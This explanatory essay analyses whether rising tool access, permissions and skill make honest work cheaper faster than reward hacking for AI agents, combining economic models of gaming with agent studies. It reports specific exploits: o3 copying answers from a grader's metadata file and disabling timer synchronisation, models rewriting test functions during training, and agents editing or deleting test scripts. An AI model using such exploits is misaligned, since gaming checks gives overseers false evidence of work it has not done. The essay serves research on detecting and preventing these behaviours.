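# Whether more tools, permissions and skill make honest work cheaper faster than cheating

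## Two routes to the same score and what each costs

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing the task as its designers intended. It matters most for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files and call other software. Developers keep giving these agents more tools and wider permissions, and new models are more skilled than old ones. These changes reduce the effort needed for both honest work and cheating. Whether agents cheat more or less as they improve depends partly on which effort falls faster.

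*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a case that allows a comparison of the tool calls used for honest work and for cheating. The task gave an agent a 50-megabyte log from a computer service and asked for the identifiers of all requests that fell in a certain time window and had certain error codes. The honest method takes about eight tool calls: the agent parses the log with a short program, filters it, removes duplicates and writes out the list. In one run, o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, listed the contents of the task directory, found a metadata file that belonged to the grading software and that the task description never mentioned, and copied the answers from it in two calls. The answers were right, so the grader passed the run, but a separate monitor that logged every file the agent read flagged it. When Thaman removed the metadata directory, the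 same agent solved the task honestly.

### What counts as an exploit

A proxy is a measured score that stands in for what designers want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. In the log task, the proxy was a match between the agent's list and the grader's. The agent can legitimately produce a match by searching the log. Copying the grader's file is an exploit, a way to get a high score without doing the intended task.

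A route can save effort without being an exploit. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) don't count an unconventional method as an exploit if it follows the task's protocol and demonstrates the ability being tested. An agent that wrote one clever command to search the whole log in two calls would have saved as much effort as o3 did, without cheating.

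The exploit rate, which is the share of runs in which an agent used an exploit, is hard to compare across studies because they differ in what they count. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests new AI models, reports that o3 often wrote code to read the answers to a set of programming problems when the environment contained no answers. METR still counted these runs as reward hacking because the habit probably came from cheating in training. Huang and colleagues, in the part of their study where they allowed agents to cheat, counted only exploits that cleared the pass mark.

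The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. If an exploit earns that score, training strengthens the exploit. A model under test receives no reward, but METR still uses the term for tests because it takes cheating there as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where the score did count. "Cheating" is the everyday word for exploits in both training and tests.

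### Tools, permissions and skill

An agent's action space is everything it can do, given its tools, permissions and skill, each of which can change separately. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety lab Apollo Research, illustrates the difference between tools and permissions with a social media site. An agent may have the software to open the site and read posts but lack authorisation to publish, or it may be authorised to publish but have no way to reach the site. Tools and permissions together make up the agent's access. Skill is the model's own ability, and it limits how much of that access the agent can use.

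The agent used all three in the log task. Its tool was a command line, its permissions let it read the metadata directory, and it had the skill to recognise that a file nobody had mentioned held the answers. Thaman's remedy changed only the agent's access. Researchers call such a change hardening, which means altering a task's environment so that exploits are harder to find or use.

The command line was useful for both routes, since the agent would also have needed it to parse the log. This overlap is typical and makes the effect of a wider action space hard to predict. A designer can sometimes remove a stray file without affecting the honest route, but can rarely do the same with a general-purpose tool.

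### What a route costs

Execution cost is the effort of carrying out a route once the agent knows it, measured in tool calls, tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), time or money. Some slight evidence suggests that models respond to it even when nothing is at stake. In *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark on agents that use broader tools than they need, models preferred tools with fewer required arguments, even when they already had the values for the extra arguments.

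Most routes sometimes fail, so a success takes more than one attempt on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate the expected cost of a success by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. A solution that takes four calls and works half the time needs an average of eight calls per success, as does an exploit that takes two calls and works a quarter of the time. If the chance is zero, the expected cost is infinite, as it became for the metadata exploit when Thaman removed the file.

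The formula assumes independent attempts and one fixed chance of success, so it holds for a single task but can mislead for a mixture of tasks. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%. Trying every task once succeeds 50% of the time on average, which is two attempts per success. Allowing a second attempt on the failures raises this to about 2.5 attempts per success, because most of the failures are hard tasks. It would have stayed at two if every task had a 50% chance. In recorded runs of one coding agent on 500 software tasks, allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the average cost per completion from about $0.70 to $1.32.

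That average doesn't show how steeply the cost rises with repeated attempts. Each additional success cost about $3 on the second attempt, $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth. If an exploit on these tasks cost a flat $5 (an invented figure), it would be more expensive than a success from a first or second honest attempt but cheaper than one from a third. An agent's average cost of honest work is therefore a poor guide to when cheating would be cheaper. The comparison has to be made task by task, because the result is quite different on hard tasks.

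Discovery cost is the effort of finding out that a route exists. In the log task it was tiny, because a directory listing was enough. METR describes a more demanding exploit, in which o3 was asked to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program traced back through the running software to the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and disabled the synchronisation that the timer relied on. Working out such an exploit the first time takes effort, but repeating it may take little, and training can carry the knowledge from one task to the next. METR also found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on a set of tasks where the model could read the entire scoring function as on another set where it usually could not. Easier discovery is one explanation, but METR offers others, including that the first set may have been harder.

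The remaining part is the deterrent, which is any added disadvantage of using an exploit, such as expected punishment or a trained reluctance to cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) draw on a tradition in criminology of preventing crime by raising the effort and risk of an offence, and on findings that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty. In the simplest arithmetic, certainty and severity are interchangeable. For example, a one-in-four chance of a penalty equivalent to 16 calls adds an expected four calls to cheating, the same as a certain penalty of four.

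It is much less clear whether language models respond to a threat of detection in this way. Ozer and Nti gave five models small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. In half of the 600 runs, they added a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. The notice had no clear effect on cheating, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, while two Claude models never cheated. Since none of the models could get a full score honestly, the effort that honest work takes cannot explain this difference. A trained reluctance to cheat is a likelier explanation, and it must have been strong in the Claude models.

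### The choice rule

Write *L* for the cost of the legitimate route, *X* for the execution cost of the exploit and *D* for the deterrent, all in the same unit and with unreliability already counted in. The agent takes the exploit when

*X* + *D* < *L*.

In the log task, *L* was about 8 and *X* was 2. If the rule holds and tool calls are a fair measure of effort, the deterrent in that o3 run was equivalent to less than six calls.

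The rule applies only once the agent knows of the exploit, so it leaves out the effort of finding it. It also assumes that the agent will pursue the score by one route or the other, but an agent can instead stop and report that it failed, as an honest agent should when the tests contradict each other. The rule is a guess at how a model will behave after RL has favoured whatever earns the score more readily, and it doesn't require the model to do the calculation itself.

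A permission that opens an exploit doesn't change an agent's behavior until the exploit, counting any deterrent, takes less effort than honest work. Suppose a new permission makes possible an exploit that takes five calls, and the deterrent is equivalent to four more, for a total of nine. If the agent's tasks take eight calls to do honestly, its behavior doesn't change, and an evaluator who tested it the next day would find the permission harmless. If the agent later meets tasks that take twelve calls to do honestly, it starts to cheat, even though nobody has widened its access since.

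*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three narrow tools and three with broader privileges than the task needed, and any of the six could do the job. The researchers then made the narrow tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Each failure makes the narrow tools look less reliable, and so likely to take more effort, and the model starts using the broad permissions it had all along. The parallel is loose, because using an overly broad tool is not the same as cheating on a score. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used broad tools more readily than GPT-5.2, doing so unnecessarily in 64.9% of scenarios.

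Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, come closer to a direct test. They trained two small language models with RL on programming problems and let both models rewrite the function that tested their solutions. Both ended up cheating when trained on medium and hard problems. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly to the end of training, but the weaker Llama-3.2-3B still turned to cheating. The models had the same permission in every case, but honest attempts earned reward more often in some cases than in others. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards learning at each step, and cheating took over sooner when the limit was tighter.

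Their results complicate the rule in one respect. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps of training, before honest work had proved difficult. Most of those attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the models' own solutions could not pass, and the models stopped trying for a while. So the open permission did attract attempts, but the effort each behaviour took seems to have decided which one lasted.

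### When equal savings change the choice

A worked example shows what the rule implies for skill. The number of calls each route takes to carry out comes from the log task, but the deterrent of four calls and the later changes are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Legitimate route | Exploit plus deterrent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Cheats |
| Skill halves both execution costs | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Works honestly |
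| Tasks become twice as hard | 8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Cheats |

Skill cut the execution costs of both routes by the same proportion, and the agent still switched from cheating to honest work because the deterrent did not shrink. If skill multiplies both execution costs by some fraction *s*, the agent cheats only while *s*(*L* − *X*) is greater than *D*. With these numbers that means *s* above two-thirds, so cutting both costs by more than a third ends the cheating. Without a deterrent, equal proportional cuts could never change the choice. They would also leave it unchanged here if skill halved the deterrent along with the execution costs, for instance because a more skilled agent was better at escaping notice. Honest work would then cost 4 and cheating 1 + 2, so the agent would go on cheating.

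In the last row, harder tasks undo the improvement by doubling the number of calls honest work takes, back to eight. Copying a file takes the same effort however hard the problem is, so the exploit still takes one call. Cheating now has an advantage of three calls, up from two at first. People do give more capable agents harder work, so the improvement in the middle row may not last long in practice.

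"Cheaper faster" can therefore refer to the proportional reduction in calls or the absolute one, and the two can give opposite answers. Between the first row and the second, both routes fell by 50%, but honest work saved four calls and the exploit saved one. The agent's choice depends on how the absolute difference, *L* − *X*, compares with the deterrent. Suppose instead that skill had cut the exploit by 50%, to 1 call, and honest work by only 40%, to 4.8. The exploit would have had the larger proportional reduction, but the agent would still have switched to honest work, because 4.8 is less than 5, the total for the exploit and the deterrent.

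## Economic models of genuine effort and gaming

The choice rule takes the scoring as given. Economists have long studied how to design the scoring, asking how an employer, teacher or lender should reward work that they can measure only in part, when people will respond to the measure. They call an exploit "gaming" or "manipulation", and the legitimate route "improvement" or "effort". They devised their models for people, but the mathematics applies to any agent that picks whatever earns the best return on its effort.

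### Effort follows measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. A teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. If work on one makes work on the other harder, a bonus for test results draws effort away from higher-order thinking. The harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the bonus for a competing duty should be. If an essential duty is impossible to measure and every hour on one duty is an hour lost to the other, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. This result depends on the assumption that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus.

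A teacher who neglects thinking skills is still teaching, so the neglect is not an exploit. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives a version of the model that includes an exploit. Measured output is *e*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₁ is genuine effort and *e*₂ is manipulation, but the employer benefits only from *e*₁. A bonus on measured output therefore leads the worker to do some of both.

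Simple cost functions show how much genuine effort and manipulation a bonus produces. Suppose genuine effort costs the agent *c*₁*e*₁²/2 and manipulation costs *c*₂*e*₂²/2. The agent increases both until another unit would cost more than the bonus *b*, which gives *e*₁ = *b*/*c*₁ and *e*₂ = *b*/*c*₂. If *c*₂ is a quarter of *c*₁, the agent does four units of manipulation for every unit of genuine work, whatever the size of the bonus. If greater skill then halves both *c*₁ and *c*₂, the agent does twice as much of each, and the ratio stays the same. The ratio changes only if skill reduces one cost by a larger proportion than the other. Unlike the log-task example, Holmström's model has no fixed deterrent, although he notes that an agent may dislike manipulation on moral grounds.

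Holmström's main example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which paid its branch managers to sell more products to each customer and measured their performance daily. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank made about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. The tighter goals were harder to meet honestly, while opening a fake account presumably took no more effort than before. The same change occurs in the last row of the log-task example, where cheating returned when the tasks became harder.

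Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask which side activities an employer should permit during working hours. In their model, the worker keeps working until the effort of another hour outweighs the commission for it, so the commission alone determines total hours. It also determines how long the worker spends on each side activity. Permitting another activity changes neither, so all the time for it comes out of the employer's task. For example, a worker who is busy for eight hours and has two side activities of one hour each gives the employer six hours. Permitting a third that takes an hour and a half reduces that to four and a half.

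An employer should permit a side activity only if it is worth more than the work it displaces. When performance is hard to measure, the employer should pay a low commission. Side activities then attract more of the worker's time, so the employer should forbid more of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom see bureaucratic rules as a sensible response to poor measurement. The side activities in their model don't raise the worker's measured score, so they are distractions rather than exploits. Still, the result supports giving an agent the narrowest permissions where its score is least trustworthy.

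### Studying, cheating and the grading scheme

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when any scoring rule could get an agent to put its effort into a chosen activity. In their model the agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among several activities. The evaluator can't see how the agent divides it and observes only certain features, such as marks. A matrix gives the conversion from one to the other: its entry *α*ⱼᵢ is the amount that one unit of activity *j* contributes to feature *i*. The value of feature *i* is

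*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(Σⱼ *α*ⱼᵢ *x*ⱼ),

where *x*ⱼ is the effort spent on activity *j* and *f*ᵢ is an increasing function, usually with diminishing returns. The evaluator then chooses a rule that combines the features into one score, with the restriction that better features never lower the score. The agent knows the rule and divides its budget to get the highest score it can.

Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. Studying helps with both, while cheating on the test or copying homework answers helps with only one.

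| One unit of effort spent on | Adds to test | Adds to homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

Suppose that marks rise in proportion to effort. A unit of studying adds 2 to the student's mark on both the test and the other piece of work, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone and a unit of copying adds 3 to the other mark alone. If the test counts for a share *w* of the grade, studying adds 2 to the grade, cheating adds 3*w* and copying adds 3(1 − *w*). The teacher can therefore get the student to do nothing but study by setting *w* between one-third and two-thirds. If the grade depended on the test alone, the student would cheat.

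This is because matching one unit of studying takes two-thirds of a unit of cheating plus two-thirds of a unit of copying, or four-thirds in all, so the student would lose by switching. If cheating and copying each added 5 instead of 3, the switch would take only two-fifths of a unit of each. The student could use the remaining fifth of a unit to raise the marks further, so no grading scheme could make studying worthwhile.

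Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test. For each activity *j*, they define *κ*ⱼ as the least total effort, over all mixes of activities, that does at least as well on every feature as one unit of *j*:

*κ*ⱼ = min Σₖ *y*ₖ, subject to Σₖ *α*ₖᵢ *y*ₖ ≥ *α*ⱼᵢ for every feature *i*, and all *y*ₖ ≥ 0.

*κ*ⱼ can't exceed 1, because one unit of *j* always matches itself. If *κ*ⱼ is less than 1, some mix of activities can replace *j* with less effort, and no scoring rule will get the agent to put any effort into *j*. If *κ*ⱼ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features makes it optimal to put the whole budget into *j*. The proof of the second part relies on linear programming, in which every minimisation problem has a matching maximisation problem. Here the minimisation finds the substitute that takes the least effort, and the maximisation finds weights that reward *j* at least as well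 as anything else. The budget and the functions *f*ᵢ affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

Encouraging two activities at once is harder than encouraging one. Suppose a unit of effort adds 3 to a student's history mark if spent studying history, 3 to the physics mark if spent studying physics, or 2 to both marks if spent stealing exam papers. Replacing a unit of study in either subject would take one and a half units of theft, so a teacher could get the student to study history alone or physics alone. But splitting a unit of effort equally between the subjects adds 1.5 to both marks, and theft achieves the same with only three-quarters of a unit, so no scoring rule will get this student to study both. An exploit that raises every mark at once, as tampering with a grader might, therefore makes it especially hard to encourage work across several subjects.

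### What a new tool changes

An agent that gains a new activity can still choose every mix of activities that was possible before. The definition of *κ* then implies that the least effort needed to substitute for an existing activity either stays the same or falls. A new activity can therefore remove the incentive for an existing one but cannot restore it.

Suppose the student finds a better way to cheat on the test, which adds 4 per unit. It now takes 2/4 + 2/3, or 7/6, units of cheating to match one unit of studying, so the teacher can still find a scheme that rewards studying. But the test's share of the grade now has to be between one-third and one-half. If the teacher had set it at 60%, the student would start cheating, and the teacher could stop this by lowering the share to 40%. If the new method added 8 per unit, it would take only 2/8 + 2/3, or 11/12, of a unit of cheating to match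 one unit of studying, and no scheme would reward studying.

The second way to change *κ* is to make the intended activity more productive. If studying added 2.2 to each mark instead of 2, matching it with the exploits would take 2.2/8 + 2.2/3, or slightly more than one unit of effort, and the teacher could reward studying again. An improvement of about 9% is enough here because the exploits had only a small advantage. In general, if the other activities can match a unit of honest work with *k* units of effort, where *k* is less than 1, honest work has to become 1/*k* times as productive.

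A new tool may itself provide a legitimate activity, which supports the optimistic view of wider access. Suppose the student gains a tutor, and each unit of effort spent studying with the tutor adds 3 to both marks. Matching that gain by gaming takes 3/8 + 3/3 units, which is more than one unit even with the test exploit that adds 8, so the teacher can get the student to study with the tutor. The student no longer has an incentive to study alone, since two-thirds of a unit with the tutor raises both marks as much as a full unit alone, but the teacher has no reason to mind. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that an evaluator who would accept any of several activities needs only one of them to have a *κ* of 1.

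If a general-purpose tool raised the productivity of studying from 2 to 3 and of both exploits from 3 to 5, studying would improve by 50% and the exploits by 67%. Matching one unit of effort spent studying would still take more than one unit spent on the exploits (3/5 + 3/5 = 1.2), so with equal weights the student would keep studying. Exploits can therefore improve faster than honest work without displacing it, provided that honest work raises several measures at once and each exploit raises only one. If skill made every activity more productive by the same factor, *κ* wouldn't change.

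### When improvement costs more than gaming

The student's advantage came from having two measures. Many models have only one, a threshold that the agent has to reach. In Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022), *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, the agent takes the least costly action that gets it past the threshold, or does nothing if that action costs more than passing is worth. In one version, a loan applicant can raise several features, some by real improvement and some by gaming. If the change that raises the score most for its cost is a real improvement, the lender can apply the true standard. If that change is gaming, the lender can raise the threshold by as much as applicants would be willing to fake. This keeps out unqualified applicants but may waste a chance to get some of them to improve.

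Whether a score encourages honest work depends on both what it measures and how much effort honest work and cheating take. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) shows that a rule based only on symptoms of quality can still encourage improvement if changing the underlying cause is easier than faking the symptom. For example, a test suite measures only a symptom of working code, but it will encourage people to fix the code if that takes less effort than fooling the tests.

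In a model of a single encounter, a unit of improvement costs the agent *c*⁺ and a unit of gaming costs *c*⁻. If both raise the score equally and *c*⁺ is greater than *c*⁻, the agent never improves, whatever the threshold.

Repeated encounters can change it, because improvement lasts. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model an agent that moves up and down a ladder of levels with rising thresholds and rewards. After each period the agent keeps a fraction *γ* of its real ability, while the effect of gaming disappears. The agent values a reward in the next period at a fraction *β* of the same reward now. A unit of improvement today therefore leaves *γ* units tomorrow, which saves the agent from paying *γc*⁺ to acquire them then. That saving is worth *βγc*⁺ today, so the effective cost of improvement is

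*c*⁺ − *βγc*⁺ = (1 − *βγ*)*c*⁺.

The agent never improves if the effective cost of improvement is greater than *c*⁻, the cost of gaming. With *β* and *γ* both at 0.8, the effective cost is 0.36*c*⁺, so improvement can be encouraged only if it costs no more than about 2.8 times as much as gaming. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu simulated four combinations of costs with these values and searched for the best ladder for each.

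| Cost of improvement | Cost of gaming | Effective cost of improvement | Result with the best ladder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.29 | Steady improvement over six levels |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.54 | Steady improvement over seven levels |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.29 | Steady improvement, with one high threshold and a large reward |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.54 | Gaming |

In a one-shot model, the agent would have gamed in all four cases. In the last case, the cost of gaming is lower than even the effective cost of improvement, so no ladder could have prevented gaming.

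Passing this test doesn't guarantee honesty, because the thresholds also have to be right. In another of their simulations, gaming was easy, but not so easy that it ruled out improvement. Each promotion also slightly raised the agent's real ability, as when a teacher gives more attention to a student who did well. The agent gamed its way to the top level in four periods. It then alternated between dropping a level and gaming its way back, until the boosts had raised its ability enough to make honest effort worthwhile. It made one honest effort, in the ninth period, and stayed at the top after that.

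Whether an agent games also depends on how far ahead it looks. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), by the same three authors, shows that an agent that looks only one step ahead always games when gaming is cheaper per unit. The paper then compares the policies of never gaming and never improving. If each threshold is only a little higher than the last, never gaming can leave the agent better off in the long run. If the thresholds are badly chosen, gaming leaves the agent better off, and completely unqualified agents can reach very high levels.

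An AI agent may benefit from lasting improvement within a long project, where sound code written early makes later steps easier. This corresponds to a high *γ*. If the agent instead works on unrelated tasks and starts each from scratch, *γ* is zero and the effective cost goes back to *c*⁺.

### When the cheaper route is less reliable

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, consider routes that differ in reliability as well as cost. An applicant can manipulate, improve or do nothing, and both manipulation and improvement raise the applicant's score by a random amount. Improvement costs more but has at least as good a chance of producing any given rise. If passing is worth 1, and costs are on the same scale, the applicant prefers improvement when

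*p*ᵢ − *p*ₘ > *C*ᵢ − *C*ₘ,

where *p*ᵢ and *p*ₘ are the chances of passing by improvement and by manipulation, and *C*ᵢ and *C*ₘ are their costs. For example, if improvement costs 0.3 and manipulation 0.1, improvement has to add more than 20 percentage points to the chance of passing. An applicant who would pass 90% of the time by improving and 60% by manipulating will improve. One who would pass 100% of the time by improving and 85% by manipulating will manipulate.

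The second applicant is typical of people just below the threshold. They need only a small rise, which manipulation will probably provide, so in every version of the model they manipulate. What applicants further away do depends on the cost of improvement:

- When it is low, they improve.
- When it is moderate, those at a middling distance improve, but those further away manipulate because improvement costs too much for its small chance of success.
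- When it is high, nobody improves.

In all three cases, those furthest away may do nothing.

The prediction about near misses seems to conflict with the choice rule, under which an agent is more likely to cheat when honest work takes more effort. This is partly because improvement in this model takes the same effort however far the applicant has to go. A coding agent with one failing test left may need only a small honest fix. The prediction wouldn't apply in that case, but it would if the last test were as hard to pass honestly as all the others together.

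The condition also assumes a single attempt, and retries can reverse the choice. With one attempt, the first applicant expects a net gain of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from improvement and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from manipulation, and so chooses improvement. With unlimited independent attempts, the applicant would instead compare the expected cost of a success, as in the formula from Erol and colleagues. This is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, for improvement and 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, for manipulation, so the applicant would manipulate. An agent that can run a grader as often as it likes is in the same position as the applicant with unlimited attempts. Limiting attempts would favour the more reliable route.

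### Where the models fit AI agents badly

These papers model people, and several of their assumptions are doubtful for AI. Wang and Huang's model, which covers AI agents, is discussed later with the case against wider access.

Most of the models assume that the evaluator knows what each activity costs and how much it raises the score, but the developer of a new AI agent has to guess. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu tested the effect of wrong guesses by designing ladders for an agent that differed from the real one. In these simulations, the dangerous mistake was to overestimate the agent's capacity for honest work. When the ability the agent retained was overestimated by 10%, the agent gamed all the time in the long run and the evaluator lost 82% of the value of the best design. Underestimating the cost of improvement by 30% led to gaming 99% of the time. Errors in the other direction did little harm.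 Overestimating the cost of gaming by 30% reduced the value by 12% but caused no gaming.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also has a single agent with fixed abilities, whereas developers use the same benchmark for many AI models, and each new one has different skills. Suppose one student gains 5 points per unit of effort by cheating on the test and 3 by copying homework, while another gains 3 by cheating and 5 by copying. For each of them, a unit of studying adds 2 points to both marks. The first student studies only if the test counts for between 33% and 40% of the grade, and the second only if it counts for between 60% and 67%, so no single weighting works for both. A grade equal to the lower of the two marks would work, since neither student can raise both marks as much by splitting the same effort between cheating and copying as by studying. Ahmadi and colleagues mention a more general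 result by Alon and colleagues that nonlinear scoring rules can do better than weighted sums when agents differ in this way.

The multi-level model assumes that only improvement lasts. For an AI agent, an exploit can last too, because training can carry it from one task to the next. If the benefit of an exploit lasted as well as real ability, the factor (1 − *βγ*) would apply to both costs and cancel out, again leaving a comparison between *c*⁺ and *c*⁻. The agent would then choose gaming whenever gaming had the lower cost per unit.

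The last assumption is that the agent knows all its options and chooses the best one, so none of these models includes a search for exploits. An undiscovered exploit is equivalent to a missing row in Kleinberg and Raghavan's matrix, and finding it adds the row. The result about new activities then applies, even though nobody has given the agent a new tool or permission. An agent can therefore work honestly for a long time under a scoring rule that already favours cheating, because it hasn't yet found the exploit.

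## The case that skill makes honest work cheaper faster

The economic models show what relative levels of effort favour honest work over cheating, but they can't show how those levels change as real agents improve. The optimistic view is that greater skill favours honesty, because a capable agent can solve the task with little effort and would save little by using an exploit.

The strongest form of this argument follows from the choice rule, under which the agent cheats when *X* + *D* < *L*. Here *X* is the effort of carrying out the exploit, *D* is the deterrent and *L* is the effort of honest work. Since *X* can't fall below zero, the agent won't cheat once *L* is less than *D*, even if the exploit takes no effort. It then no longer matters whether *X* or *L* falls faster. If the deterrent in the log task was equivalent to four calls, an agent that could search the log in three would do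 so, however easy it was to copy the answers.

Skill may also keep an agent from discovering exploits, because an agent that succeeds at its first attempt has no reason to look for another way. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that coding agents working on hard problems typically made an honest attempt first and started looking for leaked answers once that attempt stalled.

The argument assumes that the deterrent to cheating doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more skilled, and that tasks don't get harder as fast as agents improve. Few researchers defend the whole argument. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue that stronger models are better at working out the intent behind a specification and rely less on brittle code, but add that the incentive to game the tests remains. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that cheating generally fell as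 models solved more problems, but they suspect it may have moved to harder ones. Gui found few attempts to cheat on easy problems, but attributes them to training. None of these studies measured the effort required for both honest work and cheating, so any conclusion about which is falling faster is an inference from their results.

### How fast honest work is getting cheaper

In October 2026, AI agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), along with similar ones for longer tasks. The average number of attempts per success is one divided by the success rate.

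| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October | Attempts per success in March | Attempts per success in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | 7.7 | 2.9 |

Suppose an exploit for the shorter tasks took no effort to use, but carried a deterrent equivalent to three honest attempts (an invented figure). Cheating would have been worthwhile in March, when an honest success took 4.3 attempts, but not in October, when it took 2.2. The optimistic view predicts this kind of change.

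The real saving is uncertain. The calculation treats every task of a given length as equally hard, so it probably understates the number of attempts. OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they had learned what agents do well, the success rate would have risen without any gain in the agents' skill. The figures also don't include the cost of an attempt. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, but heavier use and more expensive models both contributed. If each attempt had doubled in cost since March, the saving on the shorter tasks would have disappeared.

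Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. That is about 1.3 attempts per success for monitoring and four for writing the code. With the same invented deterrent, a free exploit would still be worth using on the coding tasks. The completed work may also be poor. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment.

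OpenAI's estimates cover the cost of honest work but not the cost of exploits. Finding out whether skill reduces cheating requires tests in which agents have a chance to cheat.

### Whether stronger models cheat less

SpecBench consists of 30 tasks in which an agent builds a complete program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. As it works, the agent can run visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, check whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can select, join and group data, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and the reference solution passes every test, so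 an agent that implemented the whole specification would pass both sets.

Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap

Δ = *s*ᵥₐₗ − *s*ₜₑₛₜ,

where *s*ᵥₐₗ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and *s*ₜₑₛₜ is the share of held-out tests. They made about 2,000 runs with three coding tools: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that they paired with several other companies' models. Almost all the models passed nearly every visible test. The gap was smaller for models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects that served as a rough measure of ability. No model eliminated it, however. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points.

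EvilGenie makes cheating much easier to recognise. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and put each in a folder with a blank solution file, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. The agent had ten minutes and could read or change any of these files. It could cheat by copying expected answers into its solution, by having the solution read them from the test file, or by editing the tests. The researchers withheld up to ten test cases per problem. In the main comparison, they also used several AI judges, and a person reviewed every run that any check flagged.

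Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests contained a mistake or accepted only one of several correct answers, so an honest, correct solution could fail. The table shows the results for three companies' coding tools on the other 145 problems, and the last column shows cheating on the ambiguous ones.

| Agent | Solved honestly | Failed honestly | Cheated | Used a heuristic | Cheated on ambiguous problems |
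|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 77.2% | 21.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.1% | 35.2% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% | 37.2% | 0.7% | 0% | 2 of 9 |

A heuristic here is a partial method that happens to pass many of the tests, such as always answering zero for large inputs. Gabor and colleagues count this as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking, since it may be the agent's best effort. In the remaining 3.4% of its runs, Gemini deleted the test script after passing the tests, which gained it nothing.

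Claude Sonnet 4 solved the fewest problems and took the most shortcuts, which fits the optimistic view. The other two agents fit it less well, since Gemini solved far fewer problems than Codex but cheated at the same rate on the ordinary problems and less on the ambiguous ones. These rates are also based on very few cases, because 0.7% of 145 problems is one problem.

Gabor and colleagues then compared ten models using one standard set of tools. A version revised in May 2026 includes models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the exploit rate fell with greater ability, on both ordinary and ambiguous problems, and with each later release. Across all developers, there was no significant trend over time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated far more than any other model on ordinary problems, but o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more often on ambiguous ones.

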